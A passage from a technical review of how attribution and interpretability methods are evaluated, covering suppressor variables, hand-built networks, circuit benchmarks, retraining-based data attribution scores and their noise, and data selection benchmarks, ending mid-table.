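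A newer benchmark relies on a weaker argument. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place circles, squares and triangles on crowded picture-book scenes unrelated to the label, and assume that the correct attribution is the whole shape. Their networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly, but a network might identify a triangle from one corner, and a map that marked only that corner would lose points even though it was accurate.

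The dataset can still expose a bad metric. Domeniconi and colleagues tested how well several metrics agreed with the match between map and shape. Average Drop, a popular metric that keeps only the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls, agreed least. They also used Average Drop on ordinary photographs to score a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and the map scored about as well as those from real methods.

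### Inputs that matter without predicting the label

In Hooker and colleagues' artificial example, a model could use features with no connection to the label to subtract shared noise. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a simple case with two measurements:

x₁ = z + η,  x₂ = η

Here z determines the label and η is an unrelated disturbance, so subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers z exactly. Suppose z is −1 and η is 3. Then x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, and the model x₁ − x₂ correctly outputs −1. If an evaluator replaces x₂ with zero, the output becomes 2 and the prediction changes from negative to positive.

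Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP can all give age a nonzero score, so a doctor may wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease.

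Haufe and colleagues argue that a method is unfit for scientific discovery, and for most other common uses, if it gives importance to inputs that have no statistical association with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) builds a benchmark on this definition. Many popular methods do poorly on it, which is a serious problem for a researcher looking for the causes of a disease. But the benchmark's ground truth is wrong for testing faithfulness, because a model that subtracts a suppressor variable x₂ does use x₂ to compute its output.

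Even "uses" has two meanings here. If the disturbance itself grew from 3 to 5, both measurements would rise by 2 and the output would stay at −1. The output changes only if one measurement changes without the other, as happens in most removal tests.

Suppressors also complicate tests that use planted cues. A network may have to compare part of a photograph with the rest to detect that it is unusually bright. The rest is then useful to the network even though it doesn't predict the random label, so attribution outside the altered region isn't necessarily an error. Watermarks are a safer test because a network can detect them without such a comparison.

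### Setting the weights by hand

With a planted cue, the evaluator knows what information the model must have used, but not how the model used it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose intended cues were objects in the centre and at the edge. The network classified all the training images correctly but used only the objects at the edge. They therefore designed the network as well as the data, and set the weights themselves instead of training them.

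In their main design, each image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network names the colour that covers the most pixels. It does this with ordinary network operations. To recognise a whole number n, it first uses a unit that outputs 1 if the input x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

Aᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

It then combines two of these units:

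Iₙ(x) = ReLU(Aₙ₋₁(x) − Aₙ(x))

To detect the value 5, for example, the network subtracts A₅ from A₄. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for an input of 5 and 1 − 1 = 0 for an input of 7. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values. The network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The last step turns the counts into probabilities, so pixels of rival colours lower the probability of the colour in question. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

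The design guarantees that every pixel in a patch matters and that all pixels of the same colour matter equally. To score a map, the researchers scale the attributions aⱼ to lie between −1 and 1 and compare them with a mask gⱼ, which is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the others:

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|,  recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls if a method gives weight to irrelevant pixels, and recall falls if it gives too little to relevant ones. Suppose two relevant pixels get scores of 1 and 0.4, and two irrelevant ones get 0.2 and 0. Precision is 1.4/1.6 = 0.875, recall is 1.4/2 = 0.7, and F1 is about 0.78. A method fails if its F1 is below 0.5. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and one version of LIME passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6.

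Integrated Gradients failed with black as its replacement value and passed with the actual background colour, a very dark grey. In the known answer, a removed pixel becomes background, so the black version measures a slightly different effect. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

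Zhang and colleagues then used the known answer to check removal tests. To imitate how unfamiliar inputs disrupt trained networks, they built a second version with extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count. They ranked the attribution methods by F1, using the pixels that count in favour of the prediction, and compared this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes sets of N inputs and correlates the sum of their attribution scores with the change in output.

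| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed by unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Not disturbed | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The Spearman correlation between the insertion ranking and the F1 ranking dropped from 0.42 in the original network to 0.02, practically zero, in the disturbed one. The two networks differ only in their response to unfamiliar colours, so this drop is good evidence that strange inputs can spoil a removal test.

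But 0.42 is also low, and unfamiliar colours can't explain it. F1 itself may be part of the reason. In the four-pixel example, the method ranks both relevant pixels first, which is all that insertion can reward, but its F1 is only 0.78 because it gives them unequal scores. So insertion and F1 would disagree somewhat even if both worked perfectly.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, compare hand-set networks to unit tests in software engineering, each of which checks one small piece of behaviour. One network computes a logical OR, for example, and in another, some inputs cancel the effect of others. One test exposed a bug in a popular software library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. The library applied a normalization step in the wrong place, so DeepLIFT gave large scores to inputs that had no effect on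 the prediction. When Lee and colleagues fixed the bug, the average error fell from 62.9 to zero.

### Networks with known circuits

Component attribution needs a different kind of answer key, one that lists the internal parts and connections that carry out a task (the circuit). The tool Tracr translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. But most of the resulting weights are zero, so these networks look very different from trained ones.

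*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains new transformers to follow a known circuit. It contains 86 transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. The training uses the same kind of swap as activation patching. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component of the network is supposed to compute 3x. For an input of 1, the answer is 5. Swapping in the component's activations from an input of 4 should change the answer to 12 + 2 = 14, so training rewards the network for giving 14 after the swap.

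This doesn't keep the rest of the network out of the computation. One spare component could add x and another subtract it, and the two would cancel out in every normal run. The strict version of the training therefore also swaps the activations of each spare component and penalizes the network if its answer moves away from 5. The main models had to pass both kinds of swap on every validation example.

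The guarantee covers only this kind of swap and inputs like those in training. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant that the rest of the network depends on. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but also that many researchers consider zeroing activations unreliable.

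The study used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding circuits. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits people worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. The study found no significant difference between ACDC and a gradient method that averages over several steps, though with only 16 models this doesn't show that they are equally good.

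A built-in circuit need not be the only correct description of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. A method that finds one of the others would lose points on a benchmark that accepts only the built-in circuit. The strict training reduces this problem by making spare components irrelevant, but it can't rule out every alternative.

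Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to extend the benchmark with 30 more programs and kept the eight models that passed their checks. They trained a network to recognise circuits from examples, and it reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 cases it had not seen. Since all the examples came from the same training procedure, the network may partly have learned what circuits built this way look like. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models and write that they know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

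### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

The main objection to all these tests is that the models built for them are too simple. The networks in *InterpBench* are very small, and each carries out a single algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, calls the tasks relatively simple because the circuits are hand-crafted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers.

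Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument for designed image networks. This argument works if the built model is easier than an ordinary one in every way that matters to the method, but sometimes the built model is harder.

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they ran the same tests on hand-set and trained networks. When some inputs cancelled others, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on the trained one. They suggest that cancellation in the hand-set network pushes the gradients of whole hidden layers to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. On the logical OR, gradient × input had an error of 3.29 on the hand-set network, by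 far the worst result, and 0.07 on the trained one, about the same as LIME. Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their transformers, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and suggest that this hurt some of the gradient methods.

A failure on a built model shows that a method does not work for every network of that kind. It counts against using the method on an ordinary network only if the cause is likely to be present there too. A programming error in a software library will affect any network, but gradients of exactly zero may occur only in networks whose weights someone set by hand. Researchers can usually trace the cause of a failure in a built model, which is the advantage of using one.

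Some weaknesses seem to recur across quite different models and kinds of attribution. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested GPT-2 on pairs of sentences that differed by a known sentiment word. They scored internal features that a second network had extracted from GPT-2's activations. The scores identified the effect of an inserted word fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792, but that of a deleted word hardly better than chance, at 0.520. The image methods that Zhou and colleagues tested had the same difficulty with missing watermarks.

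Success on a built model is harder to generalize to other models. The plain gradient was the best of the four methods on BERT, but anyone choosing by the LSTM results would have rejected it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train other models that must use a known feature and check whether the planned method finds it. If these models have the same architecture as the real one and are trained on similar data, the check avoids much of the difference between toy networks and real ones. It still covers only the shortcuts that the developer thought to plant.

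## Retraining on subsets of the data

When a method attributes a model's behavior to its training data, researchers can measure the correct answer by retraining the model without some of that data and seeing what changes. This works on an ordinary model, without planting a cue or setting weights by hand. The main difficulties are that retraining takes a lot of compute and that chance affects the results.

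### Leaving out one example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the loss on a test item after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. Koh and Liang could check this effect for logistic regression because training always finds that model's single best set of parameters. A deep network has many good solutions, and which one it reaches depends on the random seed, which fixes its starting parameters and the order of the data.

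Suppose a test image's loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and leaving out one training image raises the loss by 0.001 on average. If a researcher trains R models with that training image and R without it, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of 0.02 · √(2/R). Even with 800 models of each kind, the standard error is 0.001, as large as the effect.

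Training the models in pairs that share a seed makes the estimated difference in loss more precise, because much of the randomness affects both models and cancels when the researcher subtracts one loss from the other. If the two losses have a correlation of 0.99 across pairs, eight pairs give the same precision as 800 unpaired models of each kind.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) used paired runs to test a new version of influence functions. The method compresses the gradients it stores, so it can keep more detail in the same space than LoGRA, an earlier method that relies on random projection alone. The training data for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) was 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, from which the researchers picked 50 at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550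 runs.

For each of 487 test passages, the researchers averaged each training passage's effect over the seeds and compared these averages with the attribution scores. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. They chose the 50 training passages before computing any scores, so the result isn't limited to passages that seemed influential. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test passages, and another 50 training passages might give a different gap. Measuring all 1,024 passages this way would take 51,250 runs.

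### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues argue that a good attribution method should predict how a model would behave after training on a different subset of the data. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests this with large changes instead of single examples. For one test item, the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, usually each half its size.
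2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
3. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for the test item, such as the log-odds of the correct class.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by recorded output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

The method's final score is the average over many test items. For a tiny example, take four training examples, A to D, with attribution scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1. There are six subsets of half the size:

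| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 12 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 10 | 3.1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 9 | 2.0 | 3 | 4 |
| B, C | 6 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 |
| B, D | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | 3 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the LDS is 1 − 6 · 4/(6 · 35), or about 0.89.

The effects of training data are much easier to measure when half of the data is removed instead of one example. If the effects of single examples add up and have a standard deviation of s, the outputs of models trained on random halves of n examples have a standard deviation of about s√n/2. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 112 times s. But influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to the full training set, so a method could accurately predict the effect of removing one example and still be wrong about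 removing half.

Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the LDS. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, uses 100. The same models can be reused for every test item and attribution method, whereas leave-one-out retraining needs a new set of models for each training example tested.

In a larger experiment with GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues report an LDS of 0.343 for LoRIF and 0.312 for LoGRA, the same ranking as in their leave-one-out study. EK-FAC, a slower form of influence functions with a more detailed approximation of the Hessian, reached 0.394. The gradient dot product scored 0.058, and the similarity of hidden activations 0.010. Although influence functions often fail the class tests, someone who wants to predict the effect of changing the data could make a serious mistake by choosing a method based on how similar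 its examples look.

### How chance lowers the score

An LDS of 0.39 may look poor, but a perfect method wouldn't necessarily reach 1, because the retrained models' outputs also vary by chance. The usual remedy is to train several models with different seeds on each subset and average their outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much error remains. They start with the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks:

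observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of seeds per subset. The noise ratio λ is the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets after averaging over all possible seeds. The "true" correlation is the one an evaluator would get with unlimited seeds.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random noise in training is independent of the attribution scores, so it doesn't change the covariance on average. But it adds λ/R to the variance of the outputs, in units of the variance between subsets, which makes the denominator larger.

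Vary and colleagues estimated λ for an image classifier (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10) and two language models. One was BERT on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and the other was GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. If the true correlation were 0.40 in each case, their median noise ratios would give these results:

| Data | Noise ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
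|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The ratio is probably much higher for CIFAR-10 because those networks started from random parameters, while the language models all started from the same pretrained model.

Drawing more subsets doesn't solve this problem, because the formula already gives the limit of the observed correlation as the number of subsets grows. Comparing scores across datasets is therefore risky. With the usual five seeds, a method that scores 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on QNLI may be equally good on both. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer, because for any one test item, noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor. This leaves their order unchanged but makes the gaps between them smaller and harder to detect.

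In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied how many CIFAR-10 images they scored and drew subsets from, and all the attribution methods got a higher LDS with fewer images. Noise may partly explain this, because removing a given number of examples changes a small dataset more, which makes the effect of the data easier to distinguish from chance. An LDS is therefore hard to interpret without its subset sizes and number of seeds.

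### Getting the same accuracy from fewer models

Evaluators can estimate the noise and correct for it instead of averaging it away. Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset and use the differences in their outputs to estimate the variance between seeds. They divide this estimate by the number of models per subset, subtract the result from the variance of the subset averages, and use the remaining variance to compute the correlation.

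Suppose the variance between subsets is 1 and the noise ratio is 3.43, as on CIFAR-10. With two seeds, the average for each subset has a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.40/√2.715, or about 0.24. Subtracting the estimated noise of 1.715 brings the variance back to 1 and the correlation back to 0.40. In practice, both variances are estimates, so the correction isn't exact.

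The correction reduces the number of models an evaluator has to train. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces the noise but, for a fixed number of models, leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. With the best division between seeds and subsets, the error bound that Vary and colleagues prove shrinks with the cube root of the number of models, so halving it takes eight times as many models. With the correction, two seeds per subset are enough, and the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, the two-seed correction removed most of the bias that remained after ordinary averaging over 20 seeds.

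Researchers may also want to compare their results with published ones, which contain the noise of five seeds. Vary and colleagues use two seeds to estimate what the five-seed score would have been. Their estimate was as accurate as real five-seed averaging and required about two to five times fewer retrained models, depending on the dataset and method.

LDS uses Spearman correlation, so the corrected value needs converting. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, then

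Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2)

and a Pearson correlation of 0.40 becomes a Spearman correlation of 0.385. The researchers checked this in 220 settings and found average discrepancies below 0.006. The distribution wasn't exactly normal, especially on WikiText-2, but the conversion was accurate enough for comparing methods.

A separate error comes from having few subsets. On average, the Spearman correlation from M subsets differs from the true value ρ by

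3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1)

where τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. If ρ is 0.38 and τ is 0.26, four subsets give an average of only 0.31, while 100 subsets give almost exactly 0.38. Testing more items reduces the random error but not this bias. An old result in statistics provides an unbiased estimate:

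corrected Spearman = ((M + 1) · observed Spearman − 3 · observed Kendall)/(M − 2)

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four gave an error of about 3% relative to the result from 300 subsets. But even four subsets required training 160 models, because each subset's output was an average over 40 seeds. Averaging out the large random error from ranking only four subsets also took 2,000 test images.

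Vary and colleagues trained a total of 12,000 image classifiers and 16,000 language models on CIFAR-10, QNLI and WikiText-2. They published the outputs, so other researchers can evaluate a new attribution method on these datasets without retraining the models.

### Effects that don't add up

Besides noise, an LDS can be low because the test adds up scores, which assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Suppose there are only four training examples. A and B state that Marie lives in Lyon, and C and D state that Lyon is in France. A model needs both facts to infer which country Marie lives in, so the pairs AC, AD, BC and BD are useful, while AB and CD are useless.

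By symmetry, a fair method gives all four examples the same score, so all six sums are equal and the method can't rank the pairs. Unequal scores do rank them, but the ranking always has zero correlation with usefulness. AB and CD together contain all four examples, so the higher one sum is, the lower the other is. The same holds for AC and BD, and for AD and BC. The two ranks in each case therefore add up to 7, so useful and useless pairs both have an average rank of 3.5.

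Equal scores may still be a good measure of how much each example contributed, but they don't contain the information needed to predict a pair's effect. Leave-one-out retraining doesn't provide that information either, because every example has a duplicate.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, replace the sum with a model that can represent such combinations. A datamodel predicts the output of a trained model from the list of data it was trained on. In a linear datamodel, each example, or group of examples, makes a fixed contribution. The rule for Marie's country needs products as well:

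useful = (a + b − ab)(c + d − cd)

Each letter is 1 if the subset contains that example and 0 if it doesn't. For AC this gives 1 · 1 = 1, and for AB it gives 1 · 0 = 0. The same function can be written as

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) − (1 − c)(1 − d) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

This is a sum of four products, each with at most one factor per example. A tensor network datamodel learns a small number of such products from the results of retraining. Twenty-four groups of data have almost 17 million subsets, but four products with one factor per group need only 192 numbers.

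Heidari and colleagues tested this on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data. Each question required three steps of arithmetic, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several groups taught the same step, so some were interchangeable and others were useful only together. They fitted each datamodel to 1,024 subsets and measured its error on new ones, where an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The linear datamodel had an error of 0.669, and the better of the two tensor network versions had an error of 0.071.

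The linear datamodel matters here because it is fitted directly to the retraining results. Park and colleagues call this approach an oracle for LDS, although for individual training examples it may require tens or hundreds of thousands of models. Its error of 0.669 corresponds to a correlation of about √(1 − 0.669) = 0.58 between predictions and outcomes, so even nearly ideal additive scores would get only about 0.58 on this task. Noise can't be the main reason, because the tensor network predicted most of the remaining variation.

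The task was designed to contain strong interactions, and the gains on more ordinary tasks were smaller. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts about sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 0.579 of the variance and a single tensor network explained 0.668. For a news classifier, they compared estimates of each group's average contribution, measured by Shapley values and Banzhaf values. The best tensor network reduced the median error only from 0.356 to 0.329 for Shapley values and from 0.170 to 0.163 for Banzhaf values.

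Additivity can be a poor assumption when a model has to combine facts, though it is fairly good for some other tasks. Heidari and colleagues worked with at most a few dozen groups of data, and it is unclear how to learn interactions among millions of individual examples. A practical check is to divide the data into groups, retrain on random combinations of them, and use some of the results to test how well a linear datamodel predicts the results for the others. If it predicts them badly and a nonlinear datamodel predicts them well, a low LDS is weak evidence that an attribution method is poor.

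### The settings of an attribution method

Attribution methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the user chooses. For example, influence functions usually add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. Without this regularization, the inverse may not exist or may be dominated by a few unreliable directions. With very strong regularization, the Hessian hardly matters and the ranking approaches that of the gradient dot product.

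In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much hyperparameters affect LDS, using 50 retrained models for each evaluation. Raising the regularization from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions. Most of the other methods were also sensitive to at least one setting. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs the others with their default settings could easily create a gap in LDS larger than the difference between the methods themselves.

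Good settings don't always transfer to other models. Computing the scores from the model after five passes through the training data worked best for a small network on MNIST, but badly for a larger one on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Further training sometimes lowered the LDS, and Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question.

The best value for one setting can also depend on another. Park and colleagues found that TRAK sometimes did worse when it kept more dimensions of the gradients, even though this preserves more information. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK needs more regularization in this case. After they tuned the regularization, keeping more dimensions improved the score.

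LoRIF's lead of 0.032 over LoGRA in the leave-one-out comparison may be partly due to its stronger regularization relative to the gradients. Both methods set their regularization to a tenth of the average squared strength of the gradients in different directions. LoRIF averages over only the strongest directions, while LoGRA averages over all of them. With just 1,024 training passages, the gradients are zero in most directions, which lowers LoGRA's average and therefore its regularization.

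In ordinary machine learning, people choose settings by checking the model's accuracy on held-out data, which takes little compute. Choosing an attribution method's settings by LDS requires retraining many models, and anyone with enough compute to do that for a large model may not need an attribution method as much. Wang and colleagues therefore analysed mathematically how regularization affects a Pearson version of LDS, and derived an indicator for choosing the regularization value without retraining. It worked well for several versions of influence functions on several datasets, but it doesn't cover other settings.

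Some methods may need less tuning than others. Kreer and colleagues report that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings on image classifiers, and that their own method's LDS was stable over a wide range of settings. They add that good settings for their method are still poorly understood, particularly for language models.

### Removing the most influential images

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) reject LDS for these models in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. They write that it has many issues and cite two other papers, but don't explain the issues in detail. *Learning to Weight Parameters* uses LDS for diffusion models, with 64 retrained models and 500 generated images, so there is no consensus on whether to use it for them.

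One reason to doubt LDS is that it needs a single number for each output. For a generated image, this is typically the model's loss, while users usually want to know whether the model would still have produced the picture. Serrà and colleagues test this directly by retraining a diffusion model without the supposedly influential images and generating the picture again from the same noise. The new picture is very similar to the original even when a random 40% of the data is removed. So if removing the supposedly influential images changes the picture much more than removing random ones, the attribution method has found images that mattered.

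They generate 20 images, find the 2% of training images that a method ranks highest for each, remove all of these at once, and retrain from scratch. They then generate the 20 images again from the same noise and measure how similar they are to the originals. The method's score is the probability that an image changes more after this removal than after random removal, so a method that ranks images at random would score 0.5. They do this six times, for a total of 120 images.

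On CIFAR-10, the paper's own method scored 0.897 and the best earlier one scored 0.786. The gap was smaller on COCO, a collection of more varied photographs with captions, where the scores were 0.757 and 0.720. The best competing method on COCO only looked for training images with similar features, using a separate vision model, DINOv2.

This test needs only six retrained models per attribution method, plus six for random removal. But each new method removes different images and so needs new models, while LDS can reuse the same models. The test also doesn't evaluate attributions for examples outside the top 2%, or for examples that made the image less likely.

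Removing the training images for all 20 pictures together makes the methods harder to compare. A picture may change because of images removed for another picture, and the number of images removed varies between methods. For one method, the top sets for two different pictures shared 32% of their images on average, compared with 2% for random choice. This method therefore removed fewer images than random choice did, which put it at a disadvantage. Serrà and colleagues consider the overlap low enough not to affect their conclusions, and for most methods it was below 7%.

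A similar test for classifiers counts how many of the highest-ranked training examples the evaluator has to remove before retraining flips a prediction. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses it alongside LDS and calls it the brittleness test. Unlike on LDS, a method can score better on this test by finding a whole group of duplicates, since the prediction may not change until all of them are gone.

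### This model or the average one

LDS compares attribution scores with the average output of many retrained models, but the scores often come from a single model, which may be the one the user wants to understand. On CIFAR-10, single models differ a lot from the average. The noise ratio of 3.43 means that for a typical test image, about 77% of the variance between models trained on random halves of the data comes from the seed and 23% from which images they saw.

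Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", but nine out of ten retrained copies get it right. Correct estimates of each training image's average effect would do little to explain this error. A method that identified the cause in this particular model would be more useful, but its scores might predict the retrained copies' outputs poorly and so get a low LDS.

The right target depends on the decision. Someone choosing data for the next training run can't predict the effects of chance, so they need the average effect. The same is arguably true of dividing royalties among musicians whose work trained a model, a use that Serrà and colleagues mention, since few people would want their payment to depend on a random seed. But an engineer investigating a mistake by one deployed model needs to know about that particular model.

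The choice of target also affects how we should view averaging scores over several trained models, a common way to improve them. Vary and colleagues treat differences between these models' scores as noise, and their formula for the gain from averaging has the same form as the one for seeds. From as few as two models, they could usually predict the LDS of scores averaged over a larger group to within 0.01. Treating the differences as noise is sensible if the target is the average retrained model, but if the target is one particular model, averaging removes some of the information the user wants.

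In practice, the two targets overlap. Kreer and colleagues' method, the local Bayesian influence function, uses a single trained model. It repeatedly makes small random changes to the model's parameters, keeping them close to their trained values and the training loss low, and records the losses on a training example and a test item. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example counts as helpful for that item. Although the method examines only one trained model, it predicted the behavior of retrained image classifiers about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK. On a small language model, the local Bayesian influence function did worse than EK-FAC.

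The natural way to measure an example's effect on one particular model is to repeat the training run with the same seed but without that example. This is harder than it sounds because the evaluator has to decide what to do about the gap it leaves. Models train on small batches of examples, and Li and colleagues left the affected batch one example short, with seven passages instead of eight. They could instead have moved every later passage forward by one place, which would have changed all the following batches and perhaps led to a noticeably different model. Averaging over 50 seeds makes this choice less important, but for a single run it is part of the definition of removing an example.

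## Selecting, filtering and tracing training data

Retraining shows how a training example affected a model, but doing it hundreds of times is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers who study large language models therefore often judge attribution methods by how well they perform practical tasks, such as choosing better training data, removing harmful examples and finding the source of a claim. These downstream task evaluations usually take less compute and measure something users care about, but a method can do well on them for reasons unrelated to influence.

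### Finding wrong labels

Attribution methods are often used to find mislabelled training examples. To test a method on this task, an evaluator randomly mislabels some of the training examples, trains a model on the altered data, and ranks the examples by self-influence, highest first. Self-influence is an example's attribution score for the model's loss on that same example. Mislabelled examples should rank near the top, because a model can learn a correct label from similar examples but must learn a wrong one mostly from the mislabelled example itself. The evaluator checks the examples in ranked order and plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of examples checked. The method's score is the area under this detection curve.

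Suppose logistic regression classifies ten photographs as cats or dogs, and three of the photographs have wrong labels. With the gradient dot product, self-influence is the squared length of an example's gradient. If all inputs have length 1, this equals (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label.

| Examples checked | Probability of given label | Self-influence | Label | Wrong labels found |
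|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | Wrong | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | Wrong | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Right | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Right | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | Wrong | 3 of 3 |
| 6–10 | 0.70 or more | 0.09 or less | Right | 3 of 3 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.78. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 0.85 rather than 1 because finding three wrong labels takes at least three checks. The area is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of wrong labels.

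In this example, checking half the photographs is enough to find every wrong label. But sorting the photographs by their loss, −log p, would give the same order without any attribution method.

Success at detecting label errors is also weak evidence that a method explains single predictions well. Detection uses only each example's score for itself, while an explanation of a new prediction uses the training examples' scores for a different item. A method could replace those other scores with random numbers and still get the same area. Gradient cosine did best on the class tests but can't detect label errors, because it ignores gradient length. Random errors may also be easier to find than real ones, which tend to fall on hard cases such as huskies that look like wolves.

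### Choosing training data

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on three tasks, using language models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each task, a method scores training examples by their influence on a set of reference examples, and the evaluator uses the ranking to select, filter or trace data. The methods include the gradient dot product, gradient cosine, EK-FAC and LESS, a version of gradient cosine that corrects for how the optimizer scales each parameter's updates.

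The benchmark also includes simple baselines that don't estimate influence. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Hidden-state similarity compares the model's last-layer activations at the end of each text.

The first task is data selection. In the pretraining version, each method selects 100,000 of a million web passages, and a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model trains on them for 200 more steps. The reference set is LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the score is the average accuracy on seven other tests. In the fine-tuning version, each method selects 10,000 of 200,000 instruction-answer pairs for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The target is a test of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) or reasoning (BBH), and a few of its questions serve as the reference set.

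| Selection method | Pretraining | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.83 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 50.26 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 50.23 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
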